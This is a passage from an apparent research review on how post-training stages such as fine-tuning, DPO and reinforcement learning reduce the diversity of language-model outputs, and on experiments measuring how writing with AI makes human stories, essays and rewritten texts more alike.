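With a validated metric, an evaluator can score every checkpoint a developer has released and see at which stage diversity falls. The earliest such studies compared only a few stages. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) measured diversity both within and across prompts. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), that study found that RLHF lowered both kinds of diversity in summarization but made no meaningful difference in instruction following. The drop across prompts means that even summaries of unrelated texts became more alike.

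Karouzos and colleagues report that *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) traced the loss of variety on creative tasks to the reward step. Murthy and colleagues (2024) used models to simulate populations of people. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as evidence that alignment reduces the range of viewpoints or concepts across a population. A simulated population can give the right average answer even when its members differ too little, so an evaluator has to measure the spread separately.

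Karouzos and colleagues argue that earlier researchers attributed the loss of variety to particular training methods without separating the effect of the method from that of the data. They follow several versions of one model through training.

### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

The 13 checkpoints all have 7 billion parameters and share one base model. Karouzos and colleagues used 164 to 817 prompts for each of the 15 tasks and sampled 16 answers per prompt.

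The Think and Instruct models both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. Fine-tuning for Think used about 2.3 million worked solutions by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning for Instruct used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three OpenAI models. The six models in a third group, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with different rewards.

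These are the average changes in embedding distance at each stage, as percentages of the base model's distance:

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Since Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, the distances along its actual path give a clearer picture:

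| Task | Base | After Think fine-tuning | After Instruct fine-tuning | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
| Contested values (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.282 | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.327 | 0.158 | 0.115 |
| Predicting what code does (CRUXEval) | 0.239 | 0.095 | 0.218 | 0.068 | 0.062 |
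| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.061 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.078 |

On TruthfulQA and CRUXEval, the second round of fine-tuning restored more than 80% of the diversity that the first had removed, and DPO then removed most of it again. On stories and contested values, the second round restored only about an eighth of the loss, so DPO had much less to remove. The conclusion that Instruct models lose their diversity at DPO therefore fits summaries and factual questions much better than creative writing. On GSM8K, DPO increased diversity and reinforcement learning reduced it.

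Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the breadth of the fine-tuning data. Two teacher models produce a narrow range of answers, so a model that imitates them well will be narrow too. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether the answers include reasoning. In the abstract, they write that data composition determines the collapse, but in the discussion they write only that the collapse varies with data composition. Their recommendation to use several different teacher models is sensible, but they did not test it by changing only the number of teachers.

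RL-Zero kept most of its diversity partly because the training changed the model less. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models scored between 50% and 61%, close to the base model's 56%. The version trained longer on code improved the most, with first-attempt success on HumanEval rising from 1.6% to 66.5%. Its correct programs were nearly as varied in structure as the base model's (0.576 against 0.590, comparing syntax trees), but their embedding distance was lower (0.124 against 0.168). This is some evidence that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without narrowing it much, though it comes from one model on one task.

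Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that leaving out the KL penalty, as the developers of Olmo 3 did, helps because the model can then move away from a narrow starting point. This might explain the small gain in Think's last stage, but Instruct lost diversity in the same stage, also without a penalty. RL-Zero starts from the base model, so adding a penalty should help preserve the base model's variety.

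### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

Part of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in distance among all answers with the fall among correct answers only:

share due to narrowing = fall among correct answers / fall among all answers.

For IFEval, the test of following precise instructions, the distance among all answers fell from 0.349 in the base model to 0.154 in the final Instruct model. Among correct answers it fell from 0.333 to 0.155. The share is therefore 0.178/0.195, or 91%. The paper reports 83%, and its other percentages don't all match its tables of averages either:

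| Task | Share due to narrowing, as reported | Share calculated from the Instruct averages |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% | 91% |
| GSM8K | 57–64% | 65% |
| MATH-Algebra | 57–64% | 70% |
| MATH-Geometry | 57–64% | 60% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 62% |
| HumanEval | under 10% | 10% |

Small differences could come from the method of averaging over prompts or models. The MBPP figure looks more like a mix-up, because in this calculation 38% is the share due to removed errors. The general finding still holds. On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety was in failed programs, while on IFEval most of it was among good answers.

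The HumanEval figure is weakly supported, however. The base model's accuracy is 1.6% in one table and 18% in another. At either accuracy, the base model has two or more correct programs for only some of the problems, probably the easier ones.

Stories have no correct answers, so this calculation doesn't apply to them. The Vendi Score for stories fell from 6.9 in the base model to 2.6 in both finished models. GPT-4.1 mini rated the finished models' stories above the base model's in 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's diversity but won only about half of their comparisons, so their training had hardly affected story writing. Karouzos and colleagues describe the finished models' stories as better but formulaic, and they warn that language models are imperfect judges of creative writing. The base model is also easy to beat, because it often doesn't follow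 the prompt.

The study also covers only one model family at one size. Training data overlapped noticeably with six of the 15 benchmarks, although the other nine showed the same patterns. A lower average distance doesn't show which perspectives disappeared. No stage consisted only of safety training, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how much it contributed to the loss.

### Why other studies blame preference optimization

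Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), as cited by Karouzos and colleagues, found that story diversity dropped most steeply at the DPO stage. Liu also singled out DPO after comparing training stages. Dang and colleagues (2025) instead attributed the loss of diversity in reasoning tasks to supervised fine-tuning.

These findings can all be right for their respective models, because a training stage can only remove variety that earlier stages left. Suppose supervised fine-tuning and DPO push the model towards the same kinds of answer, and either one alone would reduce diversity to 40% of the base model's level. Whichever comes first will remove 60 percentage points, and the other will appear to have little effect. Karouzos and colleagues think something similar happened in Olmo 3, although they did not measure it. They suggest that the preferred and rejected answers were probably so similar after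 Think's fine-tuning that DPO had little effect.

Shypula and colleagues' results for Tulu 3 stories fit this explanation, because diversity fell more during DPO than during supervised fine-tuning. A researcher could reasonably blame preference optimization after studying only Tulu 3, or fine-tuning after studying only Olmo 3 Think.

A table of diversity losses by stage describes only one training sequence. To measure each method's effect, developers need to apply each one alone to the same checkpoint. RL-Zero does this for reinforcement learning, but the Olmo 3 comparison has no model trained with DPO alone.

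### Testing whether variety is lost or hidden

A model that always tells the same story may be unable to tell another, or it may only need a different prompt. An evaluator can test this by changing the prompt or the sampling settings but not the weights. If the variety returns at the same quality, training had only hidden it. If it doesn't, the result is less informative, because another prompt might have worked.

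Karouzos and colleagues tried to recover diversity by switching off the reasoning in the Think models. They report that this recovered no diversity on any task, but their scores for summaries clearly rose. For summaries of Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries also got worse, with GPT-4.1 mini preferring them to the reference summaries only 13% of the time, down from 38%. Much of the added variety may therefore come from poor writing, so the higher scores are not good evidence of recovery.

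They conclude that developers can't solve the problem with changes at inference time, when the model is in use, alone. That conclusion goes well beyond their test, since they did not try higher temperatures or different prompts on the finished models.

### Raising the temperature

If temperature acted on whole answers, a temperature of 2 would reduce odds of 148 to 1 between two answers to about 12 to 1. But temperature acts on each token, so a temperature of 2 also makes mistakes more likely at each of several hundred steps.

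Temperature also can't change the ranking of candidate words. If a model assigns a nonsensical word a higher probability than a good but unusual one, it does so at every temperature. According to Skobelev and colleagues, *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to miscalibrated token probabilities.

Lowering the Olmo 3 base model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, with a somewhat different top-p, reduced embedding distance by only 11% on average, compared with 62% for Think's fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues also cite Verine and colleagues (2025) for the finding that temperature cannot recover the variety that training removed.

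Temperature may be more useful for choosing an idea than for writing the answer. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a method that samples a short plan at a temperature of 1.2 and then writes the full answer from that plan at the default temperature. The sampling noise then mostly affects what the answer is about.

### Asking for several answers

Springer and colleagues tested whether planning and asking for several answers can restore a base model's diversity. They compared base models with their official instruction-tuned versions, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Every story began with "Once upon a time". A language model gave each story single-word labels for eight attributes, such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. The diversity score was the entropy of these labels, averaged over the attributes.

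The instruction-tuned models wrote stories in three ways:

- They answered the prompt directly.
- They brainstormed ideas first and then wrote a story based on them.
- They wrote several stories in one conversation, with an instruction to make them different.

Story diversity increased with model size among the base models but generally decreased with size among the instruction-tuned models. Of the three methods, asking for several stories helped most, and with it the Llama models' diversity stayed roughly constant as size increased. None of the methods reached the base models' level of diversity.

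This shows that these prompts didn't make the loss disappear. It doesn't rule out that another prompt would, although Springer and colleagues say it does. The base models' scores also include low-quality and off-topic stories, as the researchers acknowledge, so even a good prompt shouldn't be expected to close the whole gap. The widening gap between base and instruction-tuned models at larger sizes is more convincing, because it's unlikely to be caused by larger base models writing worse.

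### Verbalized sampling

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the loss to typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar text. As Skobelev and colleagues describe the finding, raters tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that perfectly reproduced the raters' judgements would have the same bias.

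The effect is easy to add to the theory of reward training. Suppose raters give each answer a bonus of α · log π_ref(y), where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model. The optimum becomes

π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where R is now the reward without the bonus. Without the bias, two equally good answers keep their original odds, such as nine to one. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the odds become 81 to 1. The conventional answer crowds out the unusual one even though nobody considers it better.

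As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, along with the probability of each. A request for one joke typically gets the most familiar joke, while a request for five typically gets a list of different ones. The version of the prompt in *Gacha Decoding* also includes an instruction to sample the answers randomly from the full distribution. Zhang and colleagues report that the method produces 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct prompting in creative writing, without loss of factual accuracy or safety.

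Much of this gain may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with plain requests for many answers, on simple questions that have several valid answers. These are the shares of valid answers that each model found when it could give up to 50:

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for all answers | 88.6% | 89.8% |
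| The same request, with probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| Plain request in the system prompt | 72.0% | 68.1% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 79.2% | 68.6% |

Adding probabilities improved Llama's coverage a little with the first prompt and more with the second. For GPT-4o, it reduced coverage with the first prompt and barely changed it with the second. The choice between the two basic prompts mattered more than the probabilities. These questions are very different from creative writing, so the result doesn't refute the gains for stories and jokes, but it means a test of verbalized sampling should include a plain request for the same number of answers.

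More varied outputs may also appear in the wrong proportions. *Sample What You Say* (2026) points out that researchers have tested verbalized sampling mainly on diversity and on distributions the model already knows. The only target distribution they specified was that of a fair die. Proportions don't matter to a novelist who just wants varied character names, but a researcher simulating voters needs each opinion to appear about as often as it does among real voters.

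### Instructions and examples

Dierking and colleagues show how hidden variety can become harder to reach as training continues. They trained models to favour one side of a cultural value dimension, such as individualism versus collectivism, using questions that each described an everyday situation and two reasonable actions. They ran supervised fine-tuning separately for each side of six such dimensions on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. They also tested DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

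At each checkpoint they measured default collapse, which is how strongly the model favours the trained side when nobody specifies a perspective, and in-context steerability, which is its ability to follow a perspective described in the prompt. They counted a multiple-choice question as steerable only if the model chose the right action for each side when told to take that side's perspective, so a model that always picks the trained side scores zero on steerability.

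With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability declined more gradually, so early in training the other perspective was mostly missing from ordinary answers but still available on request. Both effects extended to topics not in the training data, and a weaker KL penalty made steerability worse.

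The test format also affected the result. Some checkpoints no longer chose the untrained side in multiple-choice questions but could still produce arguments for it in open-ended responses. With more training, that ability declined too. An evaluator who used only multiple-choice questions would have concluded too early that the perspective was lost.

To find out why steering failed, Dierking and colleagues asked the models which of the two actions matched a described perspective. Most failures were on questions where the models could not identify the matching action. In only a small share did they recognize it but not follow the instruction. Further fine-tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost steerability and mostly preserved the default. Developers may therefore be able to keep a model's default consistent without giving up its ability to adapt.

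It is less clear whether this extra training uncovered an existing ability or taught the model a new one. Dierking and colleagues say their one-sided training is not meant to represent deployed models, whose post-training combines many goals. Still, their distinction is useful for any diversity test, because repeated samples of a neutral prompt measure only the model's default behavior.

An evaluator could also test for hidden variety by putting several very different stories in the prompt and then asking for a new one. The examples should have different subjects from the test prompt, or the model could borrow their ideas. The evaluator should give the base model the same examples, because they may make its answers more varied too.

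### Restoring variety by changing the weights

If prompts don't work, developers can change the model. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores the original pretrained weights in some layers of a post-trained model. In three model families, this produced the most diverse answers to open-ended questions of the methods compared, and a high share of the answers remained correct. Restoring the same number of layers at the beginning or end of the model worked less well.

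The advantage remained when all the models used verbalized sampling, so prompting alone had not brought out all the possible variety. This suggests that post-training damages diversity more in some layers than in others, and that the remaining post-trained layers can still produce varied and correct answers. It doesn't prove that the recovered variety had survived in the post-trained weights, because that variety may come from the restored layers.

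Skobelev and colleagues tried further fine-tuning on human data. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. Its inverse is an effective number of answers, equal to the Vendi Score of order 2 when answers are either identical or completely different. They divide the model's collision probability by the human one:

R = C(model) / C(human).

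A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective answers as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it has more.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families on questions from three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group, and they compared the models' answers with those of real respondents from that group. Three of the models gave much less varied answers than people did, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 survey answers, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

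Fine-tuning on less data could make the problem worse. Qwen3.5-2B started close to the human level, but its ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey early in fine-tuning before recovering.

On programming problems, the two Qwen models initially wrote more varied solutions than people did, and the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions brought all four closer to the human level. Comparing models with people therefore reveals excess variety as well as lost variety, whereas a comparison with a base model would count the excess as an advantage.

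They also prove that

|C(model) − C(human)| ≤ √KL(human ‖ model).

A model that fits human answers closely enough must also match their diversity, but matching diversity doesn't guarantee a good fit. If 70% of people say yes and 30% say no, a model that reverses the percentages has the same collision probability, 0.58, but misrepresents what people think. A good diversity ratio therefore needs a separate check that the model gives each answer about as often as people do.

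More supervised fine-tuning made the models in Springer and colleagues' study less diverse, whereas diversity rose in Skobelev and colleagues' study. Springer and colleagues used instruction data, whose answers vary less in content than a base model's, while Skobelev and colleagues used answers from many people. In both cases the model moved towards the diversity of its training data, which also fits the difference between Think and Instruct in Olmo 3. Fine-tuning on human data can therefore restore a useful range of answers, but the new variety may come from the data, so it doesn't show that the old variety was still in the model.

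Springer and colleagues try to prevent the loss by separating the choice of content from the writing. They describe the probability of an answer as

p(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z), summed over plans z,

where x is the prompt and z is a plan, such as a topic and a setting. R describes which plans the model chooses, and Q describes how it turns a plan into an answer. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both. Their method is designed to change only Q:

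1. During pretraining, add short annotations about topic, domain, actions and people to the beginning of each document, so that the model learns a wide range of plans.
2. During fine-tuning, include annotations but don't train the model to predict them.
3. When the model is in use, let it generate an annotation first and then an answer that follows it.

In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the method closed about 85% of the diversity gap between standard fine-tuning and the base model on the story test. It also beat standard fine-tuning on three other diversity benchmarks. These results suggest that a fine-tuned model can still write about many subjects if something else keeps its choice of subject varied. The method needs annotations from pretraining onwards, so it can't restore diversity in a model already trained without them.

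### Metrics as training targets

Other methods reward diversity directly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that select rare but good answers, give more weight to unique ones, or reward novelty and surprise. These methods are also a useful test of the metrics, because training can raise a diversity score without fully restoring the variety that matters, as happened with Sun and colleagues' word-based reward.

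An evaluator should therefore judge such methods by a metric not used in training, and report length and quality alongside it. The same applies when a language model does the measuring. Dierking and colleagues let developers specify how often each perspective should appear, then use a language model during training to identify the perspectives in the answers. If that model also graded the result, its mistakes would count as successes, so the final evaluation should use a different model or human raters.

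## Measuring homogenization in creative writing by people who use models

A model that produces similar outputs doesn't necessarily make its users' writing similar. A novelist may keep only one detail from a suggested plot, while a student may paste in whole paragraphs. To find out whether writing becomes more alike across many writers, researchers have to compare the finished texts.

Most of these studies compare people who use a model with people who write alone. They measure the effect of using AI, not the effect of alignment, because many people sharing an unaligned model might also write more similar texts. Only one of the experiments described here includes a base model.

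### How a writing experiment works

A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Assign writers at random to write with or without a model, on the same topics.
2. Collect the finished texts and, if possible, record which words came from the model.
3. Compare each text with the others from the same condition.
4. Ask other people, who don't know how the writers worked, to rate the quality of each text separately.

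Random assignment is important because people who choose to use a model may already write differently from those who don't. In the third step, researchers usually give each text a homogenization score, which is its average similarity to the other texts on the same topic in its condition. A condition's score is the average of its texts' scores.

Quality ratings can't replace this comparison, because a reader who sees only one story about a talking whale may find it original without knowing that twenty other writers had the same idea.

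Like distances between answers to one prompt, these scores are not independent, because one unusual text shifts the scores of all the others on its topic. An ordinary t-test assumes independence, so it can make a difference look more certain than it is. A permutation test avoids this problem. The evaluator shuffles the condition labels among the texts on each topic many times, recomputes the difference each time, and checks how often shuffling produces a difference at least as large as the real one.

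### Story ideas from GPT-4

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people in the United Kingdom each write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote without AI, the second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and the third could request up to five. Writers could not change the prompt that produced the ideas or paste an idea into their story. In the two AI groups, 88% of writers requested at least one idea.

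Another 600 participants read about six stories each and rated them on nine-point scales, before learning whether the writers had used AI. The novelty score is the average of three ratings, for how novel, original and rare the story was. The usefulness score covers whether the story suited young readers and could become a published book. These are the differences from the group that wrote alone:

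| Measure | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, 9-point scale | +0.21 (5.4%) | +0.31 (8.1%) |
| Usefulness, 9-point scale | +0.19 (3.7%) | +0.45 (9.0%) |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, 100-point scale | +0.87 | +0.72 |

Stories written with AI ideas were on average a little better than those written alone, but more alike. The percentages imply that stories written alone averaged about 3.8 for novelty, so even the best group stayed below the middle of the scale. Before the task, all writers took a creativity test in which they named ten words as different from each other as possible. Writers with low scores gained the most from the AI ideas, while those with high scores gained little.

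Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer has a reason to use the model because it improves their own story, but if everyone does so, readers get a narrower range of stories.

### Reading the similarity scale

The similarity score is 100 times the cosine similarity between a story's embedding and the average embedding of all the other stories in its group. Among the stories written alone, the scores ranged over 8.10 points. Doshi and Hauser divide the two increases by this range and get 10.7% and 8.9%. These percentages compare the increases with the gap between the most and least typical human stories, so they don't mean that the stories became about 10% more alike.

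A range depends only on the highest- and lowest-scoring stories and tends to grow with the size of the group, so the standard deviation is a more stable unit. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, 95 of them would typically span about five standard deviations, which would make one standard deviation about 1.6 points. The increases would then be about 0.54 and 0.44 standard deviations, which is a moderate effect.

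Comparing a story with an average embedding also gives higher values than comparing pairs of stories. In a large group, the score is close to the square root of the average similarity between pairs. If the score rose from 90.0 to 90.9, the average similarity between pairs would rise from 0.81 to about 0.83, and the mean embedding distance would fall by about 8 or 9%. Post-training cut the distance between Olmo 3's own stories by more than half. The two figures come from different embedding models and tasks, but a smaller effect isn't surprising when people do the writing.

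The similarity probably comes from the ideas themselves. Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the first GPT-4 idea its writer received, or with a random GPT-4 idea on the same topic if the writer hadn't requested any. Stories by writers who could request ideas were about 4 points closer to the GPT-4 idea than stories written alone, which is good evidence that writers followed the suggestions.

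The experiment doesn't show that the increase in similarity is specific to AI. People choosing from a short list of story ideas by a human author might also have written more similar stories, but the experiment had no such group. It also didn't test a base model, so it can't show whether GPT-4's post-training made the stories more alike. Similarity increased slightly less in the group with up to five ideas than in the group with one, but the gap of 0.15 points is too small to conclude that more ideas preserve variety.

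### A base model, an aligned model or no model

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, come closest to isolating alignment. They hired 38 writers to produce argumentative essays of about 300 words on ten topics, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. The writers worked in three settings:

- alone
- with suggestions from davinci, OpenAI's base version of GPT-3
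- with suggestions from text-davinci-003, an InstructGPT model that OpenAI had trained on human feedback

In each session, a writer completed three essays in random order, one in each setting and each on a different topic. This produced 100 essays per setting, ten on each topic. When a writer pressed Tab, the program offered five continuations of up to 30 tokens. Writers had to request suggestions at least five times per essay but didn't have to accept any. Both models ran at a temperature of 0.9, with otherwise identical generation settings.

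Writers relied on the two models almost equally, which a fair comparison requires. With either model, they requested suggestions about nine times per essay and accepted about 70% of the time. InstructGPT wrote 32% of the characters in its essays, and the base model wrote 36%.

Padmakumar and He measured similarity with Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and with BERTScore. They also had GPT-3.5 summarize each essay as about seven key points, to compare arguments as well as full texts. To calculate the proportion of unique key points, they grouped similar ones and divided the number of groups by the number of points.

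| Measure | Alone | Base model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of full essays, Rouge-L | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.162 |
| Similarity of full essays, BERTScore | 0.604 | 0.613 | 0.632 |
| Similarity of key points, Rouge-L | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Similarity of key points, BERTScore | 0.631 | 0.628 | 0.644 |
| Unique five-word sequences | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Unique key points, strict grouping | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
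| Unique key points, loose grouping | 54.3% | 51.4% | 49.4% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were the most alike on every measure. Overall, essays written with the base model were not significantly more alike than those written without a model, though that doesn't prove the base model had no effect. With strict grouping of key points, most of the loss of diversity appeared only with InstructGPT, but with loose grouping, the base model accounted for more than half of it.

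The evidence is also less certain than the significance tests suggest. Essays written with InstructGPT differed significantly from those written alone on four to seven of the ten topics, depending on the measure. By the same kind of t-test, key points from the base-model and solo essays also differed significantly on five topics, although their overall averages were close. Either the base model had opposite effects on different topics, or the tests were too sensitive to a few unusual essays. Padmakumar and He ran permutation tests on the share of unique key points, which was still significantly lower with InstructGPT than in both other settings, but they did not run them on the similarity scores.

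Ten essays per setting also received quality ratings. The averages for relevance, grammar and depth were all between 3.8 and 4.3, with no significant differences. A sample this small could miss a moderate change in quality, so the study doesn't show whether quality improved as variety fell.

### How the aligned model's text affected the essays

The program recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could separate the models' words from the writers' own. The writers' own phrases were about as repetitive when they wrote alone as when they wrote with either model, and their own key points were no more alike with InstructGPT than with the base model. The extra similarity came from the text InstructGPT contributed. Its five suggestions at any one point were also more alike than the base model's, with an average Rouge-L of 0.20 compared with 0.11.

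Many of the repeated phrases came from the essay question. "On animal welfare when humans" occurred 12 times in the InstructGPT essays. The most frequent phrases in the essays written without a model were more often generic, such as "but on the other hand". Some of the measured similarity therefore comes from restating the question, which reduces diversity much less than if the writers had all made the same argument. The fall in unique key points suggests that the arguments also became more alike.

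A model that repeats itself a lot can still make finished essays only slightly more similar if people write most of the text. Suppose a model writes a third of every essay. If someone picks one passage at random from each of two essays, both passages come from the model only one time in nine. If two passages by the model have a similarity of 0.25 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.15, the average is about 0.16. If the model wrote 80% of every essay, the average would be 0.21. Homogenization could therefore grow quickly as people leave more of the writing to models, although Padmakumar and He found only a weak correlation between the share of an essay that InstructGPT wrote and its similarity to other essays.

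This experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions and satisfy raters in general, and davinci is an older base model than the one behind text-davinci-003, so the two differ in pretraining as well. A cleaner test would give writers two versions of the same model, trained with and without safety data. Both of OpenAI's models are also long out of date, and the writers could only request continuations. Someone who discusses an essay with a chatbot may adopt the chatbot's main argument as well as a few of its phrases.

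### Comparing plots

An embedding combines a story's subject, style and events in one vector, so it can miss a shared plot. Here are three invented stories:

- A girl finds a map in a bottle, sails to an island and digs up her dead grandfather's letters.
- An old fisherman follows a whale to a wreck, where he finds his lost brother's diary.
- A girl finds a map in a bottle, sells it to a pirate and opens a bakery.

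The first two stories have the same plot, in which a clue leads to a message from a lost relative. But the first and third share more words and details, so an embedding model would probably rate them as more similar. The stories in Doshi and Hauser's study all had one of three settings, which makes this kind of error likely. The measured increase in similarity could reflect shared plots, details or style.

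To measure plot similarity directly, a reader or a language model can fill in the same form for every story, with items such as what starts the action, the obstacle, the turning point and the ending. The evaluator merges equivalent answers and then calculates, for each item, the chance that two stories from the same group match. If six of ten stories end in a reconciliation and the other four each have a different ending, 15 of the 45 pairs match, or 33%. If three endings occur twice each and four occur once, only 3 pairs match, or 7%.

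Springer and colleagues' single-word story labels are a simple version of this approach, but they can't represent a sequence of events. Key points serve a similar purpose for essays, but Padmakumar and He compared them mainly by shared words, so two essays that made the same point in different words could count as different.

How many stories match depends largely on how much detail the form records. Nearly all will match if it allows an answer like "the hero overcomes a difficulty", and almost none will if it includes names and places. The evaluator should therefore fix the categories before seeing which group each story came from, and test them on sets of stories known to share a plot.

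### The average effect across studies

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 measurements of homogenization from 19 studies. Measurements from the same study share participants or procedures, so treating all 61 as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. De Rooij and Biskjaer therefore used a three-level model, which separates chance error, differences between measurements within a study, and differences between studies.

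The conference paper *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026) reports a small but statistically significant increase in similarity with AI use. The pooled effect was d = 0.334, or a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random text written with AI would be closer to the rest of its group than a random text written without AI about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The result held up in sensitivity analyses and was not explained by publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results.

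A pooled effect of this size could mean that most studies found about the same small effect, or that some found a large one and others none. De Rooij and Biskjaer report stronger homogenization when people had to produce ideas within a narrow subject than when the task was almost unrestricted. This makes sense, because a model's most obvious suggestions are more likely to coincide when there are fewer possible ideas. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the pooled effect of 0.334 applies equally to novels, advertising slogans and product ideas.

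De Rooij and Biskjaer's additional analyses suggest that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory and may continue after people stop using AI. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* reports that the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from quasi-experiments, in which researchers don't assign AI use at random. De Rooij and Biskjaer compare the pattern to fixation, in which seeing examples limits the ideas people have afterwards. If fixation is the explanation, much of the homogenization comes from many people seeing the same examples, and a more varied model should reduce it. The pooled effect can't be used to test this prediction because it covers AI use in general and doesn't compare aligned models with unaligned ones.

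### Rewriting texts with a model

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) covers more than 880,000 texts, about 778,000 of which were used to analyze trends over time. Its best-known result comes from a separate experiment with 2,000 texts, in which rewriting by a model reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21–50%.

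For that experiment, the researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer-science paper abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite them with neutral instructions, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. They scored each text's complexity as the average of five features. Four describe vocabulary, such as the share of different words and the number of words that occur only once, and the fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. They then compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting.

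| Model and instruction | Change in variance, abstracts | Change in variance, stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro, grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, grammar | +23% (not significant) | −24% |

Ten of the twelve comparisons show a significant fall in variety, though one of those falls, at 18%, is below the range given in the paper's abstract. Llama 3 made the scientific abstracts more varied when asked to correct their grammar. This increase is just short of significance on the main test, but its bootstrap interval excludes zero. The general pattern is still clear, and differences between authors can't explain it because the same texts are compared before and after the models edited them.

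Variance in complexity is a narrow kind of diversity. If every author wrote about a different subject in sentences of the same complexity, the variance would be zero. Text length also affects the vocabulary features, so rewriting that made the texts more similar in length could lower the variance even if the style didn't change. Vocabulary measures can also miss ideas becoming more alike. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, based on 372,793 essays for four American universities, proposes that models can make wording more varied while making concepts more similar.

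Rewriting mostly preserved the core content. In 87% of cases, the embeddings of the original and rewritten text had a cosine similarity above 0.95. However, OpenAI's embeddings often give high similarities. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, stories written without AI had an average similarity of 0.83 to random GPT-4 ideas on the same topic. In a small check that provides better evidence, four of the researchers compared 20 pairs of Reddit texts and rated them 2.97 out of 3 on average for preserved meaning. Independent raters would have been more convincing.

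Sourati and colleagues also tested whether rewriting hides clues about the author. They trained classifiers on other collections of original texts to predict traits such as age, political party and personality, then applied them to the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell for every trait. For age group, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected from guessing. The classifiers also misclassified Republican politicians as Democrats more often after rewriting. These results don't prove that rewriting removed all the information about the author, because a classifier trained on rewritten texts might find other clues.

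No one accepted or rejected the changes in this experiment, so it measures what happens when writers hand a whole draft to a model. All three models were aligned. Sourati and colleagues suggest that both pretraining and alignment favour common forms of language, but they did not compare the two.

### Trends before and after ChatGPT

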